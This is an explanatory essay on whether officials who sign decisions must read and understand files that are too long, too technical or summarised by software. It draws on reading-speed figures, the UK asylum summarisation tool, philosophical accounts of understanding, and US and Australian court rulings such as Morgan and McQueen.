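# Official review of files too long or too technical to understand

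## What stops an official from understanding a file

Governments assign many decisions to one named person, such as a judge, a minister, a caseworker or the head of an agency. That person is the decider, and the file is all the material that reaches her for one decision. People usually assume that she reads and understands the file before she decides. Official review becomes doubtful when she cannot, because the file is too long or too technical, or because part of it comes from software whose workings she cannot see. The problem is older than computers, and courts have had to deal with ministers who never opened the papers they signed.

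An administrative law judge at the US Social Security Administration hears appeals from people whom the agency has refused disability benefits. She is a lawyer, but her files hold hospital notes, test results and doctors' opinions. The average file grew from 166 pages in 2008 to 940 in 2020 (Federal Times, *Set up to fail*, 2021). As files grew, the agency kept its 2007 expectation that each judge issue 500 to 700 decisions or dismissals a year, according to *Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. After the hearing, the judge gives her conclusion and instructions to a staff attorney, who writes the formal decision. The agency's target for the judge to review and sign the final text is one day. She may well sign a decision about someone's heart condition without having read the whole file or being able to understand the cardiology reports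 in it.

### Volume, technical complexity and opacity

Volume is the amount of material relative to the time available to read it, so 940 pages are no great obstacle for someone with a free month. Technical complexity depends on how much specialist knowledge the material requires and how many linked steps it contains. A reader who has all week can still fail to understand a four-page dose calculation. A system is opaque when the official cannot inspect its workings, either because somebody keeps them secret or because no readable account of them exists.

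An official may struggle to understand a file because it is too long, too technical or opaque, and each problem needs a different remedy. If the file is too long, she needs more time or a summary. If it is too technical, she needs expertise, either her own or that of an adviser who can answer her questions. If it is opaque, she needs disclosure. A remedy for one problem does little for the others. A lawyer who spends extra hours on a cardiology report still lacks a cardiologist's training. A summary of a technical argument leaves out most of the steps she could not follow, so she has to take the conclusion on trust. An expert reads technical pages faster than a lay reader but still has to read all of them.

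Disclosure can make a file harder to read in full because it adds pages. In April 2015, Social Security began generally requiring claimants to submit all the evidence they knew of that related to their claims. The agency and its inspector general told GAO that the rule gave staff and judges more to review and made the annual target harder to meet.

Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity in *How the machine thinks*, an article about software that filters spam, detects card fraud and scores credit. They are deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning. Technical illiteracy is a case of technical complexity, since training or a good adviser cures it. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, as when a company hands over its formula. But disclosing the full contents of a large machine learning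 system would not help an official understand it, because they are a mass of numbers with no reasons attached. The useful thing to disclose is evidence of how the system behaves, such as how often it errs and on whom. A rule that only obliges a company to publish its code will therefore help officials less than it might appear to.

### How long 3,000 pages take

Of the three obstacles, volume is the easiest to put a number on. Suppose a file of 3,000 pages with 300 words to the page, which makes 900,000 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Then:

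900,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 3,780 minutes ≈ 63 hours

That is nearly eight working days of eight hours each, with no meetings, phone calls or other cases. Reading speed depends on the person and on how they read, so the table repeats the calculation for other rates. All the rates except the skimming range come from Brysbaert.

| Way of reading | Words a minute | Hours for 3,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Skimming, at two to four times the average rate | 476–952 | 16–32 |
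| Fast end of the normal range | 300 | 50 |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 63 |
| Difficult text, as measured in one experiment | 182 | 82 |
| Slow end of the normal range | 175 | 86 |
| Studying a text, as measured in one experiment | 54 | 278 |

The estimate of 63 hours is probably too low for careful official work. The average of 238 words a minute describes people who read for comprehension or for fun. Brysbaert left out studies in which people proofread or studied a text to retrieve facts, tasks that are closer to what a judge does with evidence. Most participants were university students reading in their first language, usually for a minute or two or a few hundred words at a time, and even in the longest study each person read for under seven hours in total. He found no sign that people read more slowly in the longer tests, so stamina may matter less than expected. Harder prose also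 slows reading. To adjust for this in English, he proposes a speed of 238 × 4.6 ÷ the average number of letters per word in the text, where 4.6 is the average for English non-fiction. A file whose words average 5.4 letters would take about 74 hours to read, at about 203 words a minute.

Re-reading also takes time. In one experiment, participants studied texts at 54 words a minute, although they read comparable ones at 189. Much of the extra time in such work goes into moving back and forth to connect one part with another, as when an official checks a witness statement against a medical record 800 pages earlier. Reading slowly does not by itself improve understanding. An eye-tracking study by Hyönä and colleagues compared readers who all read at roughly 130 words a minute. Those who kept going back to headings and topic sentences scored 83% on a summary they wrote afterwards, while those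 who read straight through scored 66%. Attention also drifts, and when Feng, D'Mello and Graesser interrupted people reading difficult texts, the readers reported unrelated thoughts at 42% of the interruptions.

Skimming reduces the time it takes to read a file. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, by Keith Rayner and colleagues, puts skimming at up to two to four times the speed of ordinary reading, with lower comprehension. It makes sense for an official to read some pages less carefully than others, since long files contain many duplicates, cover sheets and half-empty forms. But she has to choose which pages to skip before she knows what is on them.

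By the same calculation, a Social Security judge would need just under 20 hours to read a 940-page file. Five hundred such files would take about 9,900 hours, or almost five working years of 2,000 hours each. At the 2008 length, they would have taken about 1,740 hours, leaving hardly any time in the year for hearings. Yet GAO found that 81% of the judges who were available full time met the target of 500 in fiscal 2019, the year before the 940-page figure. Medical records may well average fewer than 300 words a page, and a dismissal needs less reading than a decision on the merits. But these factors would have to cut the reading by four-fifths for it to fit into a year, so it is hard to believe that most of these judges read every file word for word.

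### Files that software has summarised, scored or described

An algorithmic file is one that software has summarised, scored or generated, or one that describes software the official must approve. The software is often a machine-learning model. Such a model computes its output using numerical values that a computer has adjusted to fit many past examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A language model is a machine-learning model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can produce new text, including summaries.

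British Home Office caseworkers decide asylum claims partly on interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to turn a transcript into a short document. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, identify the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. They object that it writes new text instead of only retrieving passages, so it can leave out facts that bear on the decision. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives this objection some support. In the pilots, specialists withdrew 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete before any caseworker used them, and the summaries had no references showing where in the transcript a statement came from.

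The Home Office responds that nobody decides from the summary alone. A minister of state, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim. Caseworkers who do so can use the summary as an introduction to the transcript and a reminder of it, but they have as much to read as before. Any who skip some of that reading have a shorter file, but they cannot tell from it what is missing.

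An official may also struggle to understand a file that relies on a risk score, which is a number or band that a formula assigns to a person or case to express how likely some event is, such as a missed court date or an unpaid loan. The formula may be a table of points that anyone can add up, or a machine-learning model. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may have a file that consists mainly of one sheet with the score "8 out of 10". She can read it in a minute, but she cannot see which facts produced the 8 or how much each of them counted. She may not even know what the score measures. It could mean that eight in ten such defendants fail to appear, or only that this one ranks above most earlier defendants, few of whom failed to appear. Somebody can explain the scale to her in a sentence, but whether anybody can explain why this defendant scored 8 depends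 on the type of formula and on who, if anyone, is keeping it secret.

When an official decides whether to approve a piece of software, her decision affects everyone whose case later passes through it. The asylum tool went through this stage too, and the Home Office evaluation is the kind of document an official would use to decide whether to extend such a tool beyond its pilots. It compares 334 cases that caseworkers handled with the summaries and 95 that they handled without. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups, but the evaluation says the numbers were too small to test fully whether outcomes varied for people with different characteristics. An official could read all this in perhaps a quarter of an hour, but she would need some statistics to weigh it, because "no difference found" in a small sample may mean that the tool does no harm or that the test could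 not have detected any. The file also doesn't include the model itself. OpenAI has not published the internal values of GPT-4o, and even if it did, nobody could tell from them which fact the tool will drop from the next transcript. By April 2026 the tool had left the pilot stage, though Norris called it operational in one parliamentary answer and "not yet fully operational" in another of the same date.

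### What it means to decide

The verb "decide" covers three acts, which the Social Security procedure separates into stages. After the hearing, the judge weighs the evidence and reaches her own conclusion. When the attorney's draft comes back, she reads and edits it, and so adopts reasons that somebody else wrote. Finally she signs, which makes the document official and makes her answerable for it. The agency's targets for the three stages are ten days, seven days and one day. A judge under pressure could spend almost no time on the first two, and the signed decision might look the same.

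Software can now do some of the work that precedes a judgment. The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) arose from a British tax dispute over about £15 million, in which the taxpayers wanted documents from the revenue authority. Judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a language-model assistant, to summarise the parties' papers. He had treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and done no legal research with the tool. He wrote that the decision bore his name and that the judgment in it "has been entirely mine". He considered the case suitable for this method because it was a procedural matter on written submissions alone, with no witness whose honesty he had to assess.

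McNall took his standard from an earlier tax ruling, *Medpro*, under which a fair reading of the decision must make it clear that the judge "brought their own independent judgment to bear". *Evans* meets that standard fairly well. He accepted neither side's position whole, ordered a narrower search than the taxpayers had asked for, and refused one category of documents for reasons particular to it. But the test covers only the text of the decision, and well-written reasons can also come from a draft that the signatory merely liked. We have only his word that he checked the summaries. Checking them also took little time in that case, because the papers were five written submissions and their enclosures. To be equally satisfied with a summary of 3,000 pages, a judge would have to spend the 63 hours that the summary was supposed to save.

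A signature is easy to prove and shows who is responsible, but it doesn't show how much of the file the signatory read and understood. People disagree about how much of it an official must understand for the judgment to count as her own, and whether an official who understood less has decided the case or only signed it.

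## Theories of how much a decider must understand

Philosophers have given at least four answers to how much a decider must understand, although some of them were writing about other subjects, such as moral advice or the nature of organisations. The personal grasp account requires the decider to follow the case herself. The institutional knowledge account requires only that her office understand it. The answerability account requires her to be able to give the reasons for the decision and recognise which facts would show that those reasons do not hold. The warranted reliance account allows her to rely on a tested instrument that she cannot explain.

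The four accounts disagree about which of three hypothetical officials understands enough to decide. The first must decide whether to suspend a driver's licence over a breathalyser reading of 60, where the limit is 35. She does not know how the device measures alcohol. The second decides a planning application from a 20-page summary of a 3,000-page file. The summary is accurate and includes everything that bears on the outcome, but she has not checked it against the file. The third is a judge who must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The defendant's risk score is 8 out of 10, and neither she nor anyone else in her court can explain how the formula produced it.

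### Personal grasp

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks why it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so. Her own answer is that the friend can pass on knowledge but usually not understanding. To understand why a conclusion is true, a person must believe it, believe the right reason for it, and have six abilities. Take the conclusion that a claimant should receive disability benefits because her heart condition stops her from working. An official who understands why this is so can:

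- follow somebody else's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- reach the conclusion when she has only the medical facts;
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a claimant with a milder condition;
- supply the reason when she has only the conclusion;
- supply the right reason in the similar case.

An official might manage some of these by memorising a colleague's draft, but that would not help her with a similar case. Hills thinks people acquire these abilities through practice.

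The best argument for personal grasp is that an official with these abilities notices when a small difference in the facts should change the outcome. Hills also argues that it matters why people do the right thing. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he was told to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Similarly, an official who refuses a claim because the draft decision was a refusal has not responded to anything about the claimant.

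Hills accepts trusting others on non-moral matters, such as whether animals can suffer. On a sensible version of the account, the decider can therefore take facts from other people but must grasp how those facts lead to the outcome.

Even this version may ask too much of some officials. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and who should probably accept what the women around him tell him. Hills agrees that some people do better to find someone reliable and do what that person says. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post responding to her view, grants that relying on others is often less than ideal but says there is no proof that it is bad. This objection is serious for public decisions, because a claimant would surely prefer a correct award from an official who trusted the agency's doctor to a wrong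 refusal from one who worked everything out for herself.

Philosophers also disagree about Hills's account of understanding. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of skills in giving and following explanations leaves out first-hand experience. On Sliwa's view, a veteran caseworker who reliably sees which claims are sound but explains her judgments badly might still understand those claims.

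### Institutional knowledge

A planning file may contain a traffic study, a soil survey and a legal opinion, and quite possibly nobody in the office understands all three. Supporters of the institutional account would say that the office as a whole still understands the file. Some courts have similarly treated a department's knowledge as its minister's.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some organisations, including courts, companies and states, really are agents, meaning that they have beliefs and goals and act on both. Social scientists cannot explain what companies and states do without describing them this way, and List takes this as a provisional reason to think the description is true. His argument can be used against the objection that only people, not offices, know things.

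In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) supports the idea with a puzzle about voting. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to give up the rise if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

| Worker | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
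|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers vote on the final question, they unanimously keep the pay rise. If they vote on each condition and apply their agreed rule, they give it up. Pettit points out that a group must choose between following its members' views on every question and keeping its own views consistent. He argues that many groups choose consistency, and that the resulting judgments belong to the group rather than its members.

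The example shows how an office can have a reasoned position that nobody in it holds. That is also a problem for the institutional account, because someone who asked the three workers why they gave up the pay rise would find that they all thought it was a mistake. *Accounting for groups* also questions how well the theory describes real organisations. It uses data on a powerful international regulatory board whose group judgments broke List and Pettit's conditions in ways that the behaviour of individual members readily explained.

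The institutional account must also cover how knowledge gets from one part of the office to another. If a doctor on the third floor knows that a test result is wrong and nobody asks her, her knowledge doesn't help the claimant. A plausible version would require that the people who understood each part of the file shaped the decision. This would still leave open what the decider herself contributes, which may be only a signature.

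### Answerability

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that the power officials and companies have over other people threatens freedom and equality unless they have authority from the community and follow rules that limit how they use that power. The community cannot tell whether they meet these conditions if their decisions are impossible to explain. Lazar concludes that they must be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

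Deciders must be able to explain any decision when asked, but they do not have to volunteer an explanation each time. The explanation should cover which rules they applied, what evidence they used, and whether they treated similar cases the same way. If software was involved, the explanation should also cover whether a slight change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible for the software's design.

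Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts instead with the person affected by the decision. She argues that people need "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to decision-makers and adjust their conduct to the rules. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people did not choose to deal with. A refused claimant who does not know the rule, or which fact counted against her, can neither correct a mistake nor do better next time. Vredenburgh argues that a right to explanation protects this interest without imposing too great a burden.

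Both arguments concern what institutions owe people, and a colleague of the decider could often give the explanation. The answerability account is stricter because it requires the decider to give it herself. This requirement is practical, since she is the last person who can change the decision before it takes effect, and she will change it only if she can tell when the reasons for it have failed.

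A common objection is that people rarely know why they made a decision and invent their reasons afterwards. Lazar replies that an institution can explain its procedures, evidence and stated rationale without examining anybody's private motives. That seems right, but it does not address the case of an articulate official who signs first and finds reasons later. Asking her what would have changed her mind is probably a better check than asking for her reasons, since she cannot copy the answer from the draft.

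Another worry is that people will game a system once they know how it works. Lazar suggests that in such cases officials could explain it to the public's representatives in private. This would be enough for his argument but not for Vredenburgh's, in which the claimant herself needs the explanation.

### Warranted reliance

The explanations that Lazar and Vredenburgh want may not be available for every system. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that they are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends focusing on outcomes instead. Lazar considers a similar argument about medicine by the philosopher Alex John London. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for reasons nobody knows. Most people would choose the one that works better. If a tested instrument gives more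 correct decisions than an official's own reasoning, barring her from using it until she can explain it will harm some of the people whose cases she decides.

Lazar answers that citizens have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, so good results cannot be all that matters. He also thinks the medical example depends on conditions that official decisions often lack. In medicine, researchers can check a treatment in controlled trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Software that predicts human behaviour is harder to test, and the agency or company behind it may have different interests from the people the software scores.

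Another difficulty for the warranted reliance account is that a low average error rate is weak evidence about an unusual case. An official who relies on an instrument must at least know what kinds of cases it was tested on, or she will not notice when hers is different. So even on this account she needs some understanding of the instrument's record, though not of how it works.

### The accounts applied to the three cases

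The table shows whether each account would let the official base her decision mainly on what she has in front of her.

| Account | Breathalyser reading | Accurate summary | Unexplained risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grasp | Yes, if she understands why the reading matters | Yes, unless the outcome turns on whom to believe | No |
| Institutional knowledge | Yes, if colleagues understand the device | Yes, if a colleague read the file | No |
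| Answerability | Yes, if she knows what would make the reading wrong | Yes, if she can trace its statements to the file | No |
| Warranted reliance | Yes | Only if the summariser has a good record | Only if someone has tested it on similar defendants |

The breathalyser is easy to accept because it answers a narrow factual question. Testers can check its readings against air with a known amount of alcohol. The official can learn in a few minutes that a reading is doubtful when the device is overdue for calibration or the driver has just used mouthwash. Only a very strict version of personal grasp, one that required her to understand the chemistry, would rule out the device.

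An official who relies on a summary is a harder case. On the personal grasp account, the official can reason from the facts in the summary to a conclusion and say how different facts would change it. But if the application depends on which of two engineers to believe, whoever wrote the summary has probably already done some of the weighing. On the institutional knowledge account, it matters who the writer was, because a colleague would have read the file, but if a language model wrote the summary, perhaps nobody in the office has. List argues that software can meet the same conditions for agency as an organisation, so one might count the model as another member of the office. His argument does not show that the model has understood this planning application, however, since an agent can have beliefs and goals without understanding it.

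The official also doesn't know that the summary is accurate. Lazar argues that someone who follows horoscopes in everything and happens to do well directs her own life less fully than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. An official who trusts an untested summary that turns out to be right is lucky in much the same way. In the Home Office's asylum pilots, specialists withdrew 9% of the summaries. At that rate, an official who used summaries unchecked would have a faulty one in about one case in eleven and would not know which. Page references would help the official answer questions about the summary's contents, but not find omissions.

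The risk score fails on three of the accounts. The judge cannot say what about this defendant justifies detention, nobody in her court can tell her, and she would not recognise a mistake in the score. The warranted reliance account might still allow it, but a score like this is difficult to test. If judges detain everyone who scores 8, nobody learns how many of those people would have turned up to court. Even a well-tested score would not settle how high a risk justifies locking someone up before trial.

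It seems reasonable to combine two of the accounts. An official can rely on tested instruments and people for facts, but she should be able to justify the step from the facts to the outcome. Combining them means granting critics of personal grasp that she will not follow everything in the file. Defenders of warranted reliance will point out that she may also have to set aside a score that would have improved her decisions.

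### Why files become incomprehensible

All four accounts concern what a reader must do with the file as it stands. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, asks instead why the file is so hard to read. Her paper *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) examines how US agencies make regulations, especially the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must by law consider every comment.

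Her explanation is about who pays. Companies and campaigners who send material to an agency face no limit on its length and bear none of the cost of processing it. A sender has a reason to add a page whenever:

benefit to the sender > cost of producing the page

But the page is only worth having if:

benefit to everyone > cost of producing it + (cost of reading it × number of readers)

If a company spends an hour attaching 1,000 pages of old test reports to its comments, each person who reads them at average speed will need 21 hours. Three agency staff and two campaign groups would spend 105 hours in total. According to Wagner, court rulings make this worse by encouraging participants to send too much rather than too little.

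Wagner uses Clay Shirky's term "filter failure" for the lack of any rule that makes senders sort their material before sending it. Other parts of the legal system have such rules. Appeal courts limit the pages, margins and font size of written arguments, and trial judges can exclude evidence that wastes time.

The result can be what Wagner calls information capture, in which a party gains control of a regulation because its material costs so much to deal with. As the cost rises, poorly funded groups drop out. The agency then has more to read and loses the criticism that helped it see which issues mattered. It is left facing one well-funded side that can also threaten to sue. This can happen without bribery, to officials who resist industry pressure, and even when the dominant party isn't trying to overwhelm anyone.

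Wagner and Walker extended the theory to other areas of law in their 2019 book *Incomprehensible!*. Its main thesis is that the law encourages experts to supply more and more information "regardless of whether it is understood by those generating it" (quoted in *On Wendy Wagner's Fascinating New Book Incomprehensible!*, Yale Journal on Regulation). In *Information overload in the legal sphere*, a 2019 blog post about the book, Walker and Wagner call it superficial to blame the problem on modern life and computers. Their main remedy is to make the people who draft legal materials legally responsible for failing to communicate comprehensibly, according to The Regulatory Review's *Creating Incentives for Regulatory Comprehensibility*.

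### Objections to limiting what people send

The most obvious objection to limits on length is that they can keep out relevant evidence. A disability claimant with 900 pages of hospital notes may need the note on page 700, and she may not know that she needs it. A limit also lets a party choose what to omit, and a company that must cut its test reports from 1,000 pages to 50 is unlikely to keep the unfavourable results. A shorter document is also not necessarily clearer, because technical authors can meet a page limit by removing the explanations.

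The comparison with appeal courts is also weaker than it looks. Parties to an appeal have already presented their evidence at trial, whereas an agency may be seeing the evidence for the first time. And at trial, a US federal judge may exclude relevant evidence only if its value is "substantially outweighed" by dangers such as confusion or wasted time.

Wagner admits that the right amount of information is difficult to determine and open to dispute. She argues only that some filter is better than none, and expects agencies to find a balance by experiment. This is a fair answer for page limits, since an agency could limit the length of the argument but accept any amount of evidence if it is indexed. Holding parties legally responsible for incomprehensible submissions is riskier. The rule suits a chemical company with a team of lawyers, but it could punish a claimant who writes badly because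 she is ill or using her second language.

The theory also fits Social Security files less well than some other long files. Their growth has little to do with claimants trying to wear down a judge, but it does fit Wagner's broader point that the law itself can encourage excess, as the agency's 2015 rule on submitting evidence did.

### What changes when text is almost free

When Wagner published her article in 2010, a sender could easily attach old documents, but new argument still took time to write. A lawyer drafting two pages an hour would need 1,500 hours to write a 3,000-page submission that an official could read in 63 hours. The time needed for writing therefore limited how much new argument officials received, even though no rule did. A language model could produce a draft of that length in a small fraction of the time, but the official would still need 63 hours to read it.

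Limits on length would not solve this, because senders can also send more submissions. Ten thousand comments of two pages each would take about 420 hours to read. Staff can set aside identical form letters, but a model can word each letter differently, and somebody has to read them to find that they make the same point. Length also no longer suggests that a sender cared enough to do the work.

The software that makes text easy to produce could also help the groups that Wagner worries about. A small charity can use it to answer an industry submission, or to summarise one that it could not otherwise have read. If such summaries were reliable, reading and writing would both take less effort, and fewer groups would drop out. But the charity and the agency would then be relying on summaries they had not checked, as the planning official does. Senders would also have a reason to write for the agency's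 software instead of its staff.

A better filter might require a named person to have read each long submission and be able to answer questions about it. That person would then spend the same 63 hours as the official, which gives them a reason to shorten it. This requirement applies the answerability account to the sender and deals with Wagner and Walker's complaint that experts need not understand what they submit. Individual claimants should probably be exempt, since some of them will use a language model because they cannot put their case in writing without help.

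## Court rulings on deciders who did not read the file

People who lose a case sometimes ask a court to overturn the decision because the decider never read the file. The US Supreme Court accepted this complaint in principle in the 1930s and then made it very hard to prove. Australian courts have examined it more closely, mostly in cases about ministers who cancelled visas. The leading Australian ruling on deciders who rely on summaries is the High Court's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024).

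### The Morgan cases

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The law entitled the agents to a full hearing first. They complained that Wallace had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that if this was true, they had not had the hearing the law required. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Wallace could let an examiner take the evidence and subordinates sift and analyse it, but he himself had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified his order.

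The case went back to a lower court, where Wallace testified about what he had done. The record held over 10,000 pages of oral evidence, which would take about 210 hours to read at average speed. Wallace had "dipped into" it to get the general idea. He had then read the agents' written arguments and a transcript of the oral argument, and discussed the proposed findings with his officials.

The Supreme Court cancelled the order in 1938 because the officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted the findings and discussed them with Wallace, while the agents had no chance to see the findings and answer them. The Court declined to examine how little Wallace had read, leaving open whether reading parts of the 10,000 pages was enough.

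Wallace decided the case again, and the agents again questioned him under oath about how he had studied the record. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court upheld his new order and said that this questioning should never have taken place. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how he reached his judgment. Such a bar makes sense, because an official who had to testify about every decision would have little time to make decisions. But with the bar in place, anyone relying on the 1936 rule had to prove what an official had read and considered without questioning the official.

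### What it means to consider a document

In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister had to decide whether to recommend a grant of land to Aboriginal people, and a mining company objected. The High Court ruled against the minister. Justice Brennan wrote that a department's job includes analysing and summarising material for a busy minister, who does not hand over the decision by relying on that work. The minister need not know every detail, he wrote, only "the salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter". Chief Justice Gibbs wrote that a minister who relies entirely on a summary has not considered an important fact it leaves out. If he was bound to consider that fact, the decision is unlawful even though the mistake was the department's.

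*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) concerned a heritage law that expressly required a minister to consider a report and any public submissions attached to it. The Federal Court ruled against the minister. Chief Justice Black held that considering a document involves an "active intellectual process" directed at it, and that the effort required depends on the document's length, detail and relevance. He said staff could group identical letters and summarise technical papers, but the minister would need to read some submissions personally, such as one containing photographs.

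Another judge in *Tickner*, Justice Kiefel, made two statements that are hard to reconcile. She wrote that "a mere summary" of the representations could not be enough, because the minister would then be considering somebody else's view of them. She also wrote that he did not have to read each one himself, as long as his staff gave him a full account of their contents. Perhaps she meant that a summary is enough only if it is thorough. The main judgment in *McQueen* quotes her second statement but not her first.

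### Visas cancelled within minutes

Australian law allows the immigration minister to cancel a visa on character grounds in the national interest without hearing from the visa holder, but he must make the decision himself. In September 2016 a court set aside two such decisions, which were based on the visa holders' involvement with outlaw motorcycle gangs. A little over four hours later, the minister cancelled both visas again. He had spent at most 30 minutes on one case and 13 on the other, though the department had sent him 700 pages of supporting material, which would take nearly 15 hours to read at average speed. In his written reasons, he repeatedly said he had noted, accepted or considered particular matters. In *Carrascalao* (2017), three Federal Court judges held that he had not had time for an active intellectual process. In *Burgess* (2018), another judge came to the same conclusion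 about a minister who had spent no more than 15 minutes.

In those cases the judges could work out fairly easily when the minister had started. It was harder in the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019). Frederick Chetcuti had arrived from Malta in 1948, aged two, and had served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. The minister had cancelled his visa once, then agreed that a court should quash that decision, and planned to make a new one immediately afterwards. The emails and signed papers from 14 August 2017 established three times:

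- At 9.16 am a new set of papers, about 130 pages, was on the minister's desk.
- At 10.14 am his office learned that the court had quashed the old decision.
- At 10.25 am he signed the new one.

The minister accepted that 11 minutes was too short, but argued that he could have started at 9.16 and so had up to 69 minutes. The first judge thought this was possible, and Mr Chetcuti had to prove otherwise. The judge himself had taken over 20 minutes to read one 46-page attachment. At that pace, the whole file would take about an hour, so a minister who started promptly could only just have finished it.

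On appeal, the majority found it more likely that he had started after 10.14. In its papers, the department had asked him to consider the case after the court's order. Nobody from his office testified about when he began, and a court may draw an inference more confidently against a party who does not call an obvious witness. The judges also pointed to a mistake in the document he signed, in which he said he had considered all the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Mr Chetcuti in connection with the new decision. There was no such information, because nobody had told Mr Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. A minister who had read the papers with any care would probably have noticed and corrected the mistake.

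Mr Chetcuti won his appeal but was back in detention the same afternoon. At 2.43 pm on the day of the judgment, an official told colleagues that the appeal had succeeded and that they had to arrange his release. At about 2.56 pm another minister cancelled his visa, which had already been cancelled twice. This minister had started on the papers the day before and had spent one hour in total on more than 160 pages. He did not consider a new submission from Mr Chetcuti's lawyer, which contained an expression of remorse and recent medical records, although one official had called it "critical new information".

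In *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia upheld this decision. The law gave Mr Chetcuti no right to a hearing, so the minister could ignore the new submission. Justice Bromberg rejected the minister's argument that a decision stands whenever he could have done the work in the time available. A minister who had too little time even for a cursory look loses the case. But a minister with enough time may still not have thought about the case, so the court must also look at the quality of what he did. Mr Chetcuti could point only to the gravity of the decision and to two errors in the minister's reasons that the judge considered minor.

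### McQueen and the 28 pages

A different rule applies when the law cancels a prisoner's visa automatically. The prisoner may then make representations asking for it back. In *Plaintiff M1/2021* (2022), the High Court held that the decision-maker must "read, identify, understand and evaluate" those representations. That appears to set a high standard for how well the decision-maker must understand them, and *McQueen* raised the question of whether a minister could meet it without opening the documents.

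Joseph McQueen was a US citizen with an Australian partner. He and others sent in 213 pages of material, including his handwritten request, letters from his partner and children, course certificates and medical information. They also included a parole board's finding that he would not present an unacceptable risk to the community. The department added a 13-page submission, which summarised his case, and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing it. The minister read only the department's 28 pages and signed the draft. At 300 words a page and 238 words a minute, the two reading tasks compare as follows:

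213 × 300 ÷ 238 ≈ 268 minutes ≈ 4½ hours

28 × 300 ÷ 238 ≈ 35 minutes

The first figure is probably too high, since certificates and handwritten letters hold fewer words than a printed page. So the minister had left perhaps an afternoon's reading undone, far less than Wallace's 10,000 pages. The signed reasons stated that he had considered the documents. The lower courts found that he had not read them, and the High Court said that nobody should now accept that statement as accurate. The evidence about what he had read included a photograph of a ring binder, open at the signed page, on somebody's lap in a car.

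Two courts ruled in Mr McQueen's favour. Justice Colvin reasoned that the minister could have left the case to an official but had chosen to decide it himself, and so had to read the attachments. He said the summary could not convey the "full sense and content" of what people had written. Three judges of the Federal Court agreed on appeal. They stressed that the decision affected Mr McQueen's liberty, and noted that when a minister decides personally, there is no appeal to a tribunal that can look at the merits afresh, so the representations "stand or fall as they are". The representations were an attempt to persuade, and the department had rearranged them under its own headings. A reader might get a different impression from seeing, in Mr McQueen's own handwriting, that nothing mattered more than raising his children.

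All seven High Court judges disagreed. In a joint judgment, five of them accepted that the originals might leave a different impression, but said this did not make the decision unlawful. The statute did not specify how the minister had to learn what the representations said. He could therefore rely on a summary alone, provided it was "accurate and contains a full account of the essential content". The judges regarded the handwriting, the emotional language and the further detail about the children as elaboration. Mr McQueen had not identified any error in the summary or any representation it left out. They also noted that the lower courts, which agreed that the minister could skip some pages, had never made clear how much he had to read.

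That last criticism is strong. A court can compare a summary with a file, but it would have great difficulty enforcing a duty to read some unspecified part of the file. The High Court's answer also has a weakness, because more than half of the 28 pages argued for refusal, and the same department wrote both the summary and the argument. The judges called it settled law that a minister may adopt draft reasons if they are his actual reasons. But if he reads only one side's draft and signs it, neither he nor anyone else can easily tell whether he would have reached the same view without it. After *McQueen*, "read, identify, understand and evaluate" means that the minister must learn the essential points, by whatever means.

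### When a summary is not enough

*Carrascalao* set three limits on a minister's use of summaries, and the joint judgment in *McQueen* repeats them:

- If a summary is seriously deficient, a court may infer that the minister did not decide properly. A summary that omitted the parole board's finding might have been deficient in this way.
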